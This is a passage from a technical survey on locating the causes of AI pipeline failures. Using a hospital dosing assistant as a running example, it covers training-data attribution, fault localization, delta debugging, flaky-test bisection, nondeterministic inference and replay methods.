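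If the loss on a chart with value y is ½(θ − y)², the odd chart's gradient is 1.68 − 3.3 = −1.62, and H is 1. The formula also works with the dose, 70θ, in place of the loss on q. The dose has a gradient of 70, so the odd chart's score is 70 × 1 × (−1.62) = −113.4. Dividing by ten gives a predicted fall of 11.3 mg in the dose if this chart is removed. Retraining on the other nine charts gives a dose of 105 mg, a fall of 12.6 mg, which is close to the estimate.

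The odd chart gets a high score because it differs from the rest, and it would get the same score if 3.3 mg per kg were the correct dose for a rarer illness. The developer can therefore use high scores to decide which charts to check first, but not to determine which ones are wrong.

### Approximations for language models

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, with positive curvature in every direction. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) explains that the common remedies can also change what the formula estimates, so the score may no longer represent the effect of removing data and retraining.

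H can also be too large to invert. For a model with 4 billion parameters, it has 16 billion billion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods that avoid this problem. GradSim ignores the curvature and only compares gradients, TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates it for each layer using smaller matrices.

A test of the methods compared small language models trained with and without the sentences that contain a particular fact or grammatical pattern. For cases that only the model trained on the full data got right, the test measured how many of the ten training sentences ranked most influential contained the fact or pattern. The share was up to 86% for sentences like "there are few cars", but at most 30% for sentences like "the boy hurt himself" and at most 35% for facts.

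For facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", most of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names. These sentences may well have influenced the model, but they don't state the fact. A developer looking for the source of a wrong dose might likewise get a list of charts that merely mention the drug.

It is harder to trace an answer to its training data when many documents state the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. TRAK, a method based on compressed gradients, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but under 10% when each appeared in 50. EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout because the questions and documents shared distinctive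 words. A developer who suspects mixed-up units should probably search the charts for "lb" before calculating any gradients.

Yu and colleagues traced the poor results to two causes. First, a document's score averages over all its tokens, but only a few of them state the fact. Second, the usual loss shrinks a token's gradient by a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the token that states it keeps only 1% of its gradient. Using a different loss and keeping only the highest-scoring tokens added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of documents found across six methods.

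They also tried the new loss on an older benchmark of real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. Removing the right documents should make the model forget the facts, so a larger drop in accuracy means a better ranking. When they removed the most documents, using the new loss in TRAK increased the drop from 8% to 40%, and making both changes to EK-FAC increased it from 30% to 46%.

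### How well the estimates match retraining

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids approximating H. Its method works backwards through every step of training to calculate exactly how a tiny change in each record's weight would affect the output. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the predicted changes with the real ones. When they removed 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small language model, the rank correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. The correlation fell when they removed more data, because the method extrapolates from tiny changes.

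Tracing one output back to the training data by metadifferentiation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed for many outputs by measuring mixtures of them. They tested this on a language model with 92 million parameters.

This accuracy can fall sharply over a long training run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied MAGIC to small models that were learning arithmetic. Over a full training run of 30,518 steps, the calculation overflowed, and even a stabilised version reached a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.22. Over stretches of 100 steps in a somewhat larger model, it reached 0.86 to 0.99. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) also found that training length and learning rate affect the error of related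 methods. A developer can therefore trust such scores more for a short round of fine-tuning on hospital charts than for a model's entire training.

### From a complaint to faulty source rows

Sometimes a total looks wrong, but nobody can point to a particular wrong answer. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (2020) starts from a complaint about such a total and looks for training records whose removal would move the total in the right direction. In the influence formula, the total replaces the loss on q.

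In one test, the researchers relabelled 10% of the handwritten 1s in a training set as 7s. With a single complaint about a total, the method ranked the corrupted records almost perfectly, scoring about 1. A simpler method needed more than 200 complaints about individual images to reach 0.87. The complaint must correctly identify the total as too high or too low, but it does not have to give the exact total.

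A pharmacist could therefore complain that the assistant's average dose is too high without knowing what the average should be. But if the average rose because the hospital now treats heavier patients, the method would still return a list of suspect records, even if none of them were faulty.

The faulty row may also be in the tables the developer used to prepare the training data. Suppose a table lists the unit each clinic uses, and one entry is wrong. The preparation code could copy that mistake into 400 charts. Removing any one of these charts would change little, so each could have a low influence score. Row-level provenance links all 400 charts to the same entry, so the developer can score the clinics instead of the charts.

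The Shapley values that rank database rows can also rank clinics. A clinic's value is the average effect of adding its data, taken over every order in which the clinics could be added. Suppose the model gets 50% of doses right without either clinic's charts, 95% with clinic A's alone, 40% with clinic B's alone, and 80% with both. Adding A raises accuracy by 45 points if A comes first and 40 if it comes after B, so A's value is 42.5. Adding B lowers accuracy by 10 points if B comes first and 15 if it comes after A, so B's value is −12.5, and the developer should look at B's tables first.

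Each combination of clinics requires another run of the preparation code and another trained model, so two clinics need four models and ten need 1,024. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) calls such retraining infeasible even for moderately sized models. In-Run Data Shapley, a version that needs less computation, approximates the values within a single backward pass, according to *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026).

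### Variation between training runs

Training twice on the same data gives two different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the records are usually random. Ilyas and Engstrom held all of this randomness fixed in their tests, so their scores apply to one particular model. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09).

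This variation can easily hide the effect of one record. Suppose removing a chart lowers the model's error rate by 0.1 percentage points, while the rate varies between identical training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The developer would need about 800 runs with the chart and 800 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error.

Some researchers therefore define influence over many possible training runs. *f-INE* (2025) measures how easily someone could tell the results of training with a record from the results of training without it. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues aim to predict how the whole distribution of outputs depends on the training data, since a record can change that distribution without changing its average.

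Groups of training records can have effects large enough to measure. Lee and colleagues continued training a model that was starting to learn arithmetic, and removed one type of text at a time. The model solved none of 200 test problems after they removed the worked examples, but 148 after they removed the same amount of text at random. For the dosing model, the developer would probably learn more by retraining without any charts from the clinics that mixed up their units than by searching for the single most influential chart.

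## Software fault localization when the model runs every time

Tracing an answer back to its prompt or training data helps once somebody suspects the model. If the faulty part of the pipeline is still unknown, methods for finding bugs in ordinary software can narrow the search. These methods compare failed runs with passing runs, and most assume that the same input always gives the same result.

### Ranking parts by suspicion

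Spectrum-based fault localization requires a record of which parts executed in each run and whether the run passed or failed. It ranks parts that appear in many failed runs and few passing ones as the most suspicious. A part can be a line of code, a module or, in an AI pipeline, any step recorded as a span in the trace.

Gruber and Fraser (2023), in *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization*, list five formulas for suspiciousness, including these two:

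- Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + p))
- Tarantula = (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)

Here f and p are the numbers of failed and passed runs that included the part, and F and P are the numbers of failed and passed runs overall.

Suppose the hospital collects 1,000 requests to its dosing assistant and pharmacists check every dose. Weights from outside clinics go through a separate join, which drops the unit column. Sixty requests pass through that join, and 54 of them result in a wrong dose. The other six are for patients whose clinics record weight in kilograms, so the missing unit does no harm. Of the remaining 940 requests, 19 fail. That makes 73 failures and 927 passes.

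| Part | Failed | Passed | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join that drops units | 54 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Join for all other requests | 19 | 921 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Template, model and parser, each | 73 | 927 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

For example, the faulty join's Ochiai score is 54/√(73 × 60) = 0.82, and the model's is 73/√(73 × 1,000) = 0.27. Both formulas rank the faulty join first, although neither uses information about what a join does. An engineer who reads that join's code will then see the missing column.

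### Why the model cannot stand out

A part that runs in every request runs in all the failing ones and all the passing ones, so Tarantula always gives it a score of 0.5, and Ochiai gives it the square root of the overall failure rate. Neither score depends on whether the part is at fault.

If both joins were sound and the model miscalculated 73 of the 1,000 doses at random, about four of those errors would fall among the 60 requests from outside clinics. The Ochiai score of the join for those requests would drop to 0.06. The model would still score 0.27, which would now put it at the top of the list, tied with the template and the parser. An engineer could then use the ranking to rule out the joins, but not to tell which of the three tied parts was at fault.

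Ordinary programs also contain code that always runs, but a programmer can examine the individual lines within a module, many of which run only for certain inputs. A language model does much the same calculation for every prompt, so recording which parts of its code ran would reveal little.

A partial remedy is to treat the model as several parts, divided by the type of request it handled. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (2026) recommends profiling failures by category, subject, input length and format. The hospital can also split its requests by model version or route through the pipeline.

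It should first set aside the 60 requests from outside clinics, because the faulty join explains most of the failures and would hide any other pattern. That leaves 940 requests with 19 failures. If 80 of these requests concern infants and 16 of those fail, the Ochiai scores are:

| Part | Requests | Failed | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, all requests | 940 | 19 | 0.14 |
| Model, infants | 80 | 16 | 0.41 |
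| Model, older patients | 860 | 3 | 0.02 |

The split shows where the failures are, but the model may not be causing them. Infants' body weights may come from a separate data feed, and their doses from a separate row in the rules table. If so, that feed and that row also score 0.41.

Splitting requests by model version isolates the model better, provided that each version receives the same mix of requests. If the old version fails in 3 of 470 requests and the new one in 16 of 470, their scores are 0.03 and 0.17, which points to the new version. This comparison would not reveal a fault that both versions share.

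Small groups can also produce misleading scores. In the original 1,000 requests, a route with five requests and two failures would score 0.89 with Tarantula but 0.10 with Ochiai. Splitting the requests in many different ways is likely to produce a few high scores by chance.

### Tests that sometimes pass

Programmers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same version of the software. Gruber and Fraser give the example of a function that draws a random number from 0 to 100 and returns either "Big number" or "Small number". One test checks for "Small", so it passes about half the time. Another checks only for "number", so it always passes. The random result comes from the lines that draw and compare the number, but the standard method also marks whichever return line ran, so the list of suspected lines changes from one run to the next.

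SFFL, a variant of software fault localization, runs each test several times and compares flaky tests with stable ones instead of failing tests with passing ones. It counts a line as part of a flaky test only if every run reached it, because the random value must arise before the runs diverge. For a stable test, it counts a line if any run reached it. In an evaluation on 101 flaky tests from 48 Python projects, the best formulas let a programmer find the fault after inspecting 3.5% of the code on average.

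SFFL could help locate the faulty join. If the missing unit makes the model return 231 mg in some runs and a question about the unit in others, those requests are flaky. The join would get a high score if stable requests rarely used it. But the model runs in both flaky and stable requests, so Tarantula would still give the model a score of 0.5.

### Delta debugging

Delta debugging repeats a failing run with parts removed until only the parts needed for the failure remain. According to *DDOR* (2026), which applies it to chatbots that refuse harmless requests, its first use was to find which difference between a passing run and a failing run caused the failure. The standard algorithm, ddmin, works like this:

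1. Split the differences into two halves and test each half alone.
2. If one half still fails, keep only that half and start again.
3. If neither fails, split the set into smaller pieces. Test each piece alone, then test the whole set without each piece, and keep any smaller set that fails.
4. Stop when removing any single remaining difference makes the failure disappear.

Suppose the hospital's latest update contains eight changes, and doses are wrong after it. Change 3 switches the feed to pounds and adds a column for the unit. Change 6 drops that column in the join, so the template prints "kg" by default. Neither change causes the failure alone, so the test passes with only changes 1 to 4 applied, and also with only changes 5 to 8. The algorithm then tries removing smaller groups. The failure persists without changes 1 and 2, then without 7 and 8, and finally without 4 and 5, so the algorithm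 returns changes 3 and 6.

Both changes are causes, since the failure occurs only when both are present, but the algorithm cannot identify which one is the fault. The hospital needs the specifications to determine that. The feed correctly labels its values as pounds, so the repair belongs in the join.

Delta debugging also works on the text of a prompt. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used it in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* to shorten the worked examples in a prompt for turning programming requests into logical formulas. Six models still gave the right formulas for two test requests after delta debugging removed an average of 65% of the characters in those examples.

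They allowed for variation by testing each promising candidate twice and marking it "unresolved" instead of accepting it if the results differed. This reduces lucky successes but doesn't eliminate them. A shortened prompt that gives the right formulas for each request 70% of the time would pass all four checks 24% of the time, if the results are independent.

Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, go further by running each candidate input 30 times. They tested a lift controller, a small rover and a robot arm, all in simulation. Their method first groups the original input's failures by type and picks one type to reproduce. It accepts a shorter input if that failure occurs nearly as often as with the original input and its measured characteristics, such as timing, show no detectable difference.

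A candidate input fails "nearly as often" as the original if the odds of failure with the original are at most 1.68 times the odds with the candidate. If the original failed in 27 of 30 runs, the candidate must fail in at least 26. A candidate with a true failure rate of 90% would fall short of 26 failures about 18% of the time. The search would then keep more of the input than necessary, which is safer than discarding the cause.

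A faster version moves on after a single failing run. It saves each candidate, does the 30 runs only when a candidate passes or the search ends, and returns to an earlier candidate if those runs do not confirm the latest one. Valle and colleagues found that the shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the search had removed parts that added random variation.

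Grouping failures by type is important for prompts too. If the search removes the dosing rule, the model may produce a different dose that is probably also wrong. A test that checks only whether the dose is wrong would count this as the same failure, so the hospital should test for 231 mg specifically.

### Bisection over versions

When changes arrived one after another, a binary search called bisection can find the first bad version. An engineer tests the version halfway between the latest known good one and the earliest known bad one, keeps the half that must contain the change, and repeats. Ten steps are enough to search 1,024 versions. In the example with changes 3 and 6, bisection would return change 6, because the failure first appears when the second of the two arrives.

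A single misleading run can send the search into the wrong half. Suppose the bad version fails 90% of the time and the search has to reproduce the failure at all ten steps. With one run per step, the search succeeds 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. If the engineer takes the majority result of three runs per step, each step is right 97.2% of the time and the whole search succeeds 75% of the time.

Those figures describe the worst case, in which all ten versions tested are bad. If only five are bad and good versions never fail, the search succeeds 59% of the time with one run per step and 87% with three. When good versions never fail, it would be better to call a version bad if any of its three runs fails, which raises the worst-case figure to 99%. But if good versions fail 5% of the time, this rule would wrongly call a good version bad 14% of the time.

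The post *bayesian bisection* (2024) describes a bisection in which ten steps would have taken about four days. If the version thought to be the last good one later turned out to be bad, every version the search had marked as good would again be suspect. *Flake bisect*, a tool for testing Google's V8 JavaScript engine, first calibrates how many repetitions it needs, and stops if the failure is so rare that the number would be impractical.

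In *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023) describe a search built at Google that gives every version a probability of having introduced the bug and updates these probabilities after each test run, whereas ordinary bisection discards half the versions at each step. They compared the two methods on 13,600 test failures. When a code change had caused the failure, the new method found the change 97.5% of the time, and bisection with single runs found it 96.1% of the time. The new method's advantage was much larger for the roughly 40% of failures that were only flakes. The comparison may favour the new method slightly, because the test cases came from a system that already used it.

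Google's method assumes that a bad version always fails, though a good one may fail by chance, so it treats any version that passes once as good. This assumption does not hold for a language model, since a bad version of the dosing assistant may still give the right dose 10% of the time. One such pass would reduce the probability assigned to the true culprit to zero, and later failures could not raise it.

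*Git Bayesect* (2026) presents a tool for finding the point where a test's pass rate changed, even when both good and bad versions can pass or fail at random. One of its examples is a machine-learning pipeline that used to pass a test 95% of the time and now passes it 75% of the time.

The same calculation works for the dosing assistant. Suppose one of four successive updates, A to D, raised the failure rate from 5% to 90%, and each is equally likely to be responsible. The hospital tests the version that contains A and B but not C or D:

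| Probability of being the cause | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After a pass | 5% | 5% | 45% | 45% |
| After a second run, which fails | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% |

The pass makes A and B unlikely but doesn't rule them out, so the later failure can raise their probability again. If the hospital doesn't know the two failure rates, the tool can estimate them during the search. The tool next tests the version whose result should reduce the uncertainty most.

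It also assumes that the rate changed only once. Claude Code's decline would have violated this assumption, because Anthropic made three harmful changes and reversed them at different times. Every version must also still be available to run, which may not be true of a model that the hospital rents from a provider.

### Searching over pipeline settings

Failures can also come from a combination of settings, such as a particular data source with a particular model. *BugDoc* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) searches for such combinations by running the pipeline with new settings. The paper mentions a real case in which sales forecasts fell sharply because an outside data feed had switched from monthly to weekly figures. As with the switch from kilograms to pounds, each number could look plausible by itself.

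BugDoc's simplest search, Shortcut, starts with a failing run and a passing run that differ in every setting. It copies one setting at a time from the passing run into the failing one. It keeps the copied value if the run still fails, but if the run passes, it restores the old value and marks it as a suspected cause.

In one example, a failing pipeline uses the Iris flower dataset, the gradient boosting algorithm and version 2.0 of a library. A passing pipeline uses a dataset of handwritten digits, a decision tree and version 1.0, and scores 0.8. Switching the failing pipeline to the digits dataset leaves its score at 0.2, and then switching it to the decision tree gives 0.3. Finally, switching to library version 1.0 raises the score to 0.8, so version 2.0 is the suspected cause.

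Shortcut needs only one run per setting, which matters when runs are slow. In one of BugDoc's tests, each run trained an image generator and took about ten hours, and there were six settings with five possible values each. Trying all 15,625 combinations one after another would have taken about 18 years.

Shortcut can miss part of a cause. If two different combinations of settings each cause the failure, a swap may break one and complete the other. The run still fails, so the search wrongly rules out the setting it just swapped. Repeating the search from several passing runs makes this less likely.

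BugDoc's other search builds a decision tree from past runs, picks a combination of settings that has always failed, and tests it with new values for the others. *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* had introduced this search. In that paper's version of the example, the tree first pointed to gradient boosting. A run with gradient boosting and library version 1.0 scored 0.7, which ruled out the algorithm, and two more runs confirmed that version 2.0 was the cause.

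Under BugDoc's definition, a cause must make the pipeline fail every time. Lourenço and colleagues concede that for intermittent failures the tool may help "though without guarantee". Suppose a pipeline has ten settings, one of which makes it fail 90% of the time. BugDoc's Shortcut algorithm tests the nine harmless settings while the faulty one is still in place, and each time the pipeline happens to pass, the algorithm adds a harmless setting to the suspected causes. The chance that it names only the faulty setting is 0.9⁹, or 39%. The decision tree can instead miss the faulty setting, because a single passing run rules it out. After six tests of that setting, it remains a suspected cause only 53% of the time.

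Testing each configuration on a batch of requests would largely solve this problem. The hospital could replay 100 requests from outside clinics and call a configuration bad if more than half of the doses are wrong. If bad configurations fail 90% of the time and good ones 2%, this test would almost never misclassify a configuration. Bisection and BugDoc would then work as designed, but they would need 100 times as many pipeline runs. Detecting a change that raised the failure rate only from 1% to 2% would require much larger batches.

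### FAMAS

FAMAS adapts spectrum-based localization to systems in which several AI agents work on a task together. Since the agents act differently each time, rerunning a failed task can show which actions tend to accompany failure. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, describe the method:

1. Run the failed task 20 more times.
2. Split each log into chunks and have a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, reduce them to triples of agent, action and resulting state. One triple might record that the web agent ran a search and got the wrong results.
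3. Group the triples by agent, then have the language model cluster those that mean the same thing in different words.
4. Count how often each cluster appears in the failed and the successful runs, and calculate its suspiciousness.
5. Blame the action with the highest score.

In one example, the agents had to find the volume of a fish bag in a university paper. The web agent searched with an inaccurate description at step 3 and made the same kind of mistake at step 21. In four more runs, the two that failed used the same bad search, and the two that succeeded used a better one.

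The score starts from a standard formula called Kulczynski2, which averages f/F, the share of failed runs that contain the action, and f/(f + p), the share of runs containing the action that were failures. Suppose 15 of 21 runs fail, and a bad search appears in 12 failures and one success. Its score is ½ × (12/15 + 12/13) = 0.86. A planning step that appears in all 21 runs scores ½ × (15/15 + 15/21), which is also 0.86. Like the dosing model, the planning step runs every time, and the formula gives it almost the same score as the bad search, which is the real mistake.

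FAMAS therefore adjusts the score in several ways. A run that contains an action once adds 1 to that action's count, but each repetition within the run multiplies this contribution by 0.9. This discount is meant to lower the scores of routine steps such as planning. FAMAS also raises the score of an action that recurs in the original failed run or makes up a large share of its agent's activity.

Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on 184 failures from the Who&When benchmark. They counted an answer as right only if FAMAS ranked the action or agent responsible for the failure first, without a tie.

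| Method | Right agent | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.71% | 14.36% |
| Tarantula | 2.72% | 2.17% |
| Kulczynski2 | 54.35% | 21.20% |
| Ochiai | 54.35% | 21.74% |
| FAMAS | 57.61% | 29.35% |

FAMAS identified the right action in 54 failures, compared with 40 for Ochiai. Tarantula did worse than guessing mainly because it depends on successful runs, and for some tasks there were none. Even when some runs succeed, Tarantula gives the top score of 1 to every action that appears only in failed runs, so ties are common.

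Most of FAMAS's advantage over guessing came from one system. On 58 failures of Magentic-One, a system that Microsoft researchers built by hand, FAMAS found the right action 41% of the time, compared with 4% for random choice. On the other 126 failures, which came from automatically generated systems with short logs, FAMAS scored 24% and random choice scored 19%. FAMAS's lead over Ochiai depends on the reduction for repeated actions. When Ge and colleagues changed the factor from 0.9 to 1.0, so that repetitions no longer reduced a run's contribution, FAMAS found the right action in only 46 failures on the same benchmark.

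The clustering adds uncertainty because the counts depend on which actions a language model groups as the same. If it groups the bad search with the better search from five successful runs, the combined cluster appears in 12 failures and six successes, and its Kulczynski2 score falls from 0.86 to 0.73. If it splits the bad search into three clusters with four failures each, none of them can score above 0.63. Either mistake would rank the real cause well below the planning step. Clustering the same logs again might also give different groups and a different ranking.

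A newer model would probably cluster the actions better than Qwen2.5-72B. Ge and colleagues varied the number of reruns and the scoring formula but did not measure the accuracy of the clustering, so it is unclear how many of the 130 wrong answers were caused by clustering mistakes. More reruns would not correct a consistent clustering mistake, and they would take more time. With 20 reruns, FAMAS already took an average of 105 minutes per failure, and about four hours for failures of Magentic-One.

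## Repeating a failed request when the model's output varies

The simplest way to study a failure is to run the request again. But if the hospital resends the prompt behind the 231 mg order and gets 105 mg, it can't tell whether somebody has fixed a fault or the model just happened to answer differently. At least five things can change between two runs:

| What varies | In the dosing assistant | What would hold it constant |
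|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The model draws each token by chance | The recorded state of the random number generator |
| The order of sums | Other patients' requests change how the server rounds | Serving software in a deterministic mode |
| Hardware and software | The rerun happens on a newer processor | The same processor model, software and settings |
| The model's version | The provider updates the model without notice | A stored copy of the model, which a customer who rents it can't keep |
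| Tools and data | The weight feed returns today's row | The recorded row |

### Sums that depend on their order

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Many language models use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, in which the numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.0078 apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders:

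- 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

A language model performs so many additions for each token that changing their order slightly shifts its token probabilities. This matters when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On other hardware or in another batch, the same model gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two answers therefore continued with different words, even at temperature 0.

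The order of addition changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The programs that run on its graphics processors (GPUs), called kernels, split long sums into pieces and add the pieces in parallel. The number of pieces often depends on the batch size. Another patient's request can therefore change the rounding in this one, although the two share no data.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified differences in how requests are batched as the main reason answers vary at temperature 0, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The usual explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also gave, was that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch and still give a user varying answers, because the user doesn't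 control which batch a request lands in. Thinking Machines' remedy, batch-invariant computation, uses kernels that add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a test of batch-invariant kernels in SGLang, a program for serving language models. One prompt run without these kernels produced three or four different outputs across 50 trials with varying batches, depending on the attention kernel. Prompts cut from the same long text produced up to 18. With the batch-invariant kernels, every prompt produced the same output in every trial.

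A single changed token can alter everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then repeated them on a busier server. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs matched at almost no positions. Rounding is therefore more likely to affect a dosing model that reasons at length before it answers than one that writes only the dose.

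### How much answers vary in practice

Many providers no longer let customers set the temperature to 0. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) tested 14 commercial deployments (seven models, each available through two services). Eight rejected the setting, and four, all from Google, ignored it. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that the model ignores custom temperatures, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove the setting from their requests.

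Suzuki sent the same 70 prompts to each of 14 deployments five times a day on two days. Each prompt asked whether documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement. In 12 of the deployments, the verdict on at least one prompt changed, for example from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied".

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that ran at temperature 0 without reasoning first. Through Anthropic's service, its full output varied on 31 of the 70 prompts and its verdict on four. Through Amazon's Bedrock service, the output varied on two prompts and the verdict on none, a difference that would not show up in a log containing only the model's name.

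Gemini 3.8 Flash gave consistent verdicts within each day, but one or two verdicts changed between the days while the model's name stayed the same. An unannounced update could cause this, but Suzuki could measure the deployments only from outside and does not attribute the change to any cause.

Suzuki ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, in a batch-invariant mode on his own servers, where he could change one thing at a time. Switching to a different type of GPU changed 30 verdicts on 650 identical prompts, whereas two machines with the same type of GPU agreed on every output. Reducing the number of prompt tokens that the server could process in one step changed more than 100 of 776 outputs when eight requests ran at once, but none when they ran one at a time. Suzuki's employer sells the pipeline he tested, although these results show limits of its approach.

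Yuan and colleagues measured how accuracy varied when they ran small models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups. With 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds much more finely, the variation disappeared on those problems and nearly disappeared on other tests.

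Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. Its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, but its answers to 33 problems changed with the load. If a hospital's assistant behaved like this, a wrong dose could appear only at busy times, and a rerun at a quieter time would not reproduce it.

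### Deterministic modes and what they cost

SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, both offer a deterministic mode built on batch-invariant computation. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as a beta feature. These modes are slower because a kernel can no longer choose the fastest way to split a sum for each batch. Estimates of the cost vary widely:

| Measured by | Software | Cost of the deterministic mode |
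|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang | 34% slowdown on average, against 62% for Thinking Machines' first version |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | SGLang | Output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second |
| Suzuki, October 2026 | vLLM | 18% more time |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | SGLang | 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | vLLM | 2.8 to 10.3 times as long per token |

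The rows differ in model, hardware and workload, so they do not show a trend. Some of the largest slowdowns Xin and colleagues measured came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

Their own system, Detent, takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard mode. It keeps the fast kernels but fixes the values the server uses to choose among them, after tuning those values to the expected traffic. One workload took about four times as long with the wrong tuning as with the right one.

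Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates text in the ordinary way. For requests that need a repeatable answer, it then checks the text in fixed-size blocks and redoes any tokens that don't match. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads each batch to a fixed shape, so that ordinary kernels always add in the same order, and *BlockLock* (2026) also relies on a fixed shape. According to *CoRun*, LLM-42 is attractive when few requests need repeatable answers, but slower than batch-invariant kernels when all of them do. The hospital needs repeatable answers for every request, since any dose might need investigation.

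The hospital can use these modes only if it runs the model itself, and it has to turn them on before the failure. If it turns one on afterwards, the prompt will give the same dose every time, but that may not be the 231 mg in the order. Even a fully deterministic model can give a different answer when an irrelevant word in the prompt changes, so a replay that alters the prompt still needs care.

### Three levels of replay

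Investigators use "replay" for three different tests:

- An exact replay reproduces the failed run itself.
- A same-distribution replay runs the request many times to see how often it fails.
- A same-noise replay changes the input but keeps the random choices of the failed run.

A replay system can reproduce a run exactly even when the model's output varies, because it can return the model's recorded answers instead of calling the model. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists the conditions for this. The code and configuration must be unchanged, and the code must behave deterministically once it has the recorded results. The log must contain every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. Before returning a recorded result, the system must check that the current request matches the recorded one.

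*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses such records to test repairs. The tool returns recorded results for some parts of the pipeline and runs the others live with new code. For example, the hospital could feed the recorded answer "231 mg" to a new dose check and see whether the check stops the order. Chawla and Koul tested the tool on six recorded failures, using safety checks deliberately broken so that they let the recorded unsafe action through. Chronicle caught all of the broken checks, while a test that replaced every part with its recorded result caught none, because the new code never ran.

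Recorded results stop being useful once a repair changes the prompt. If the join now delivers 70 kg, the log has no response to the new prompt. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) makes the same point about tools and recommends an explicit rule for calls that have no match in the record. It also recommends resetting any simulated state between attempts, because an order placed in one replay could otherwise still be open in the next.

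Hidden random numbers can also make a replay differ from the original run. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing AI agents. Restoring the declared settings reproduced 42 of them, and also resetting the random number generator before each interaction reproduced 68. Most of the additional 26 had differed only in what the code printed. When they compared only the database changes and test results, the gap shrank to four runs.

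### Repeating the distribution

If the hospital rents a model and can't repeat a run exactly, it can still estimate how often the same prompt fails by running it repeatedly. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents. Its tool treats the model call as the only input it can't make repeatable, reruns the agent several times from a recorded point and reports a range for the failure rate.

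A few reruns reveal little about rare failures. A request that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of succeeding 50 times in a row. Suzuki notes that after five identical outputs, the chance of a different output on each run could still be as high as 45%.

These reruns must also use the same model and settings as the original. *DiFR* (2025) describes how to check this from recorded tokens when the provider and the investigator share a random seed, the number that starts a random number generator. The investigator recreates the random noise, computes which token the stated model would have chosen, and measures how far the recorded token departs from it. The method tolerates small rounding differences and can detect major misconfigurations even when the investigator uses a different GPU. For the hospital, a large mismatch would suggest the request had gone to the wrong model or used the wrong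 settings.

### Keeping the noise of the failed run

A same-noise replay, which reuses the original run's random numbers, is for questions about one particular failure, such as whether this patient would still have received 231 mg if the weight had been correct. A new run with the corrected weight doesn't quite answer that question, because the model draws new random numbers.

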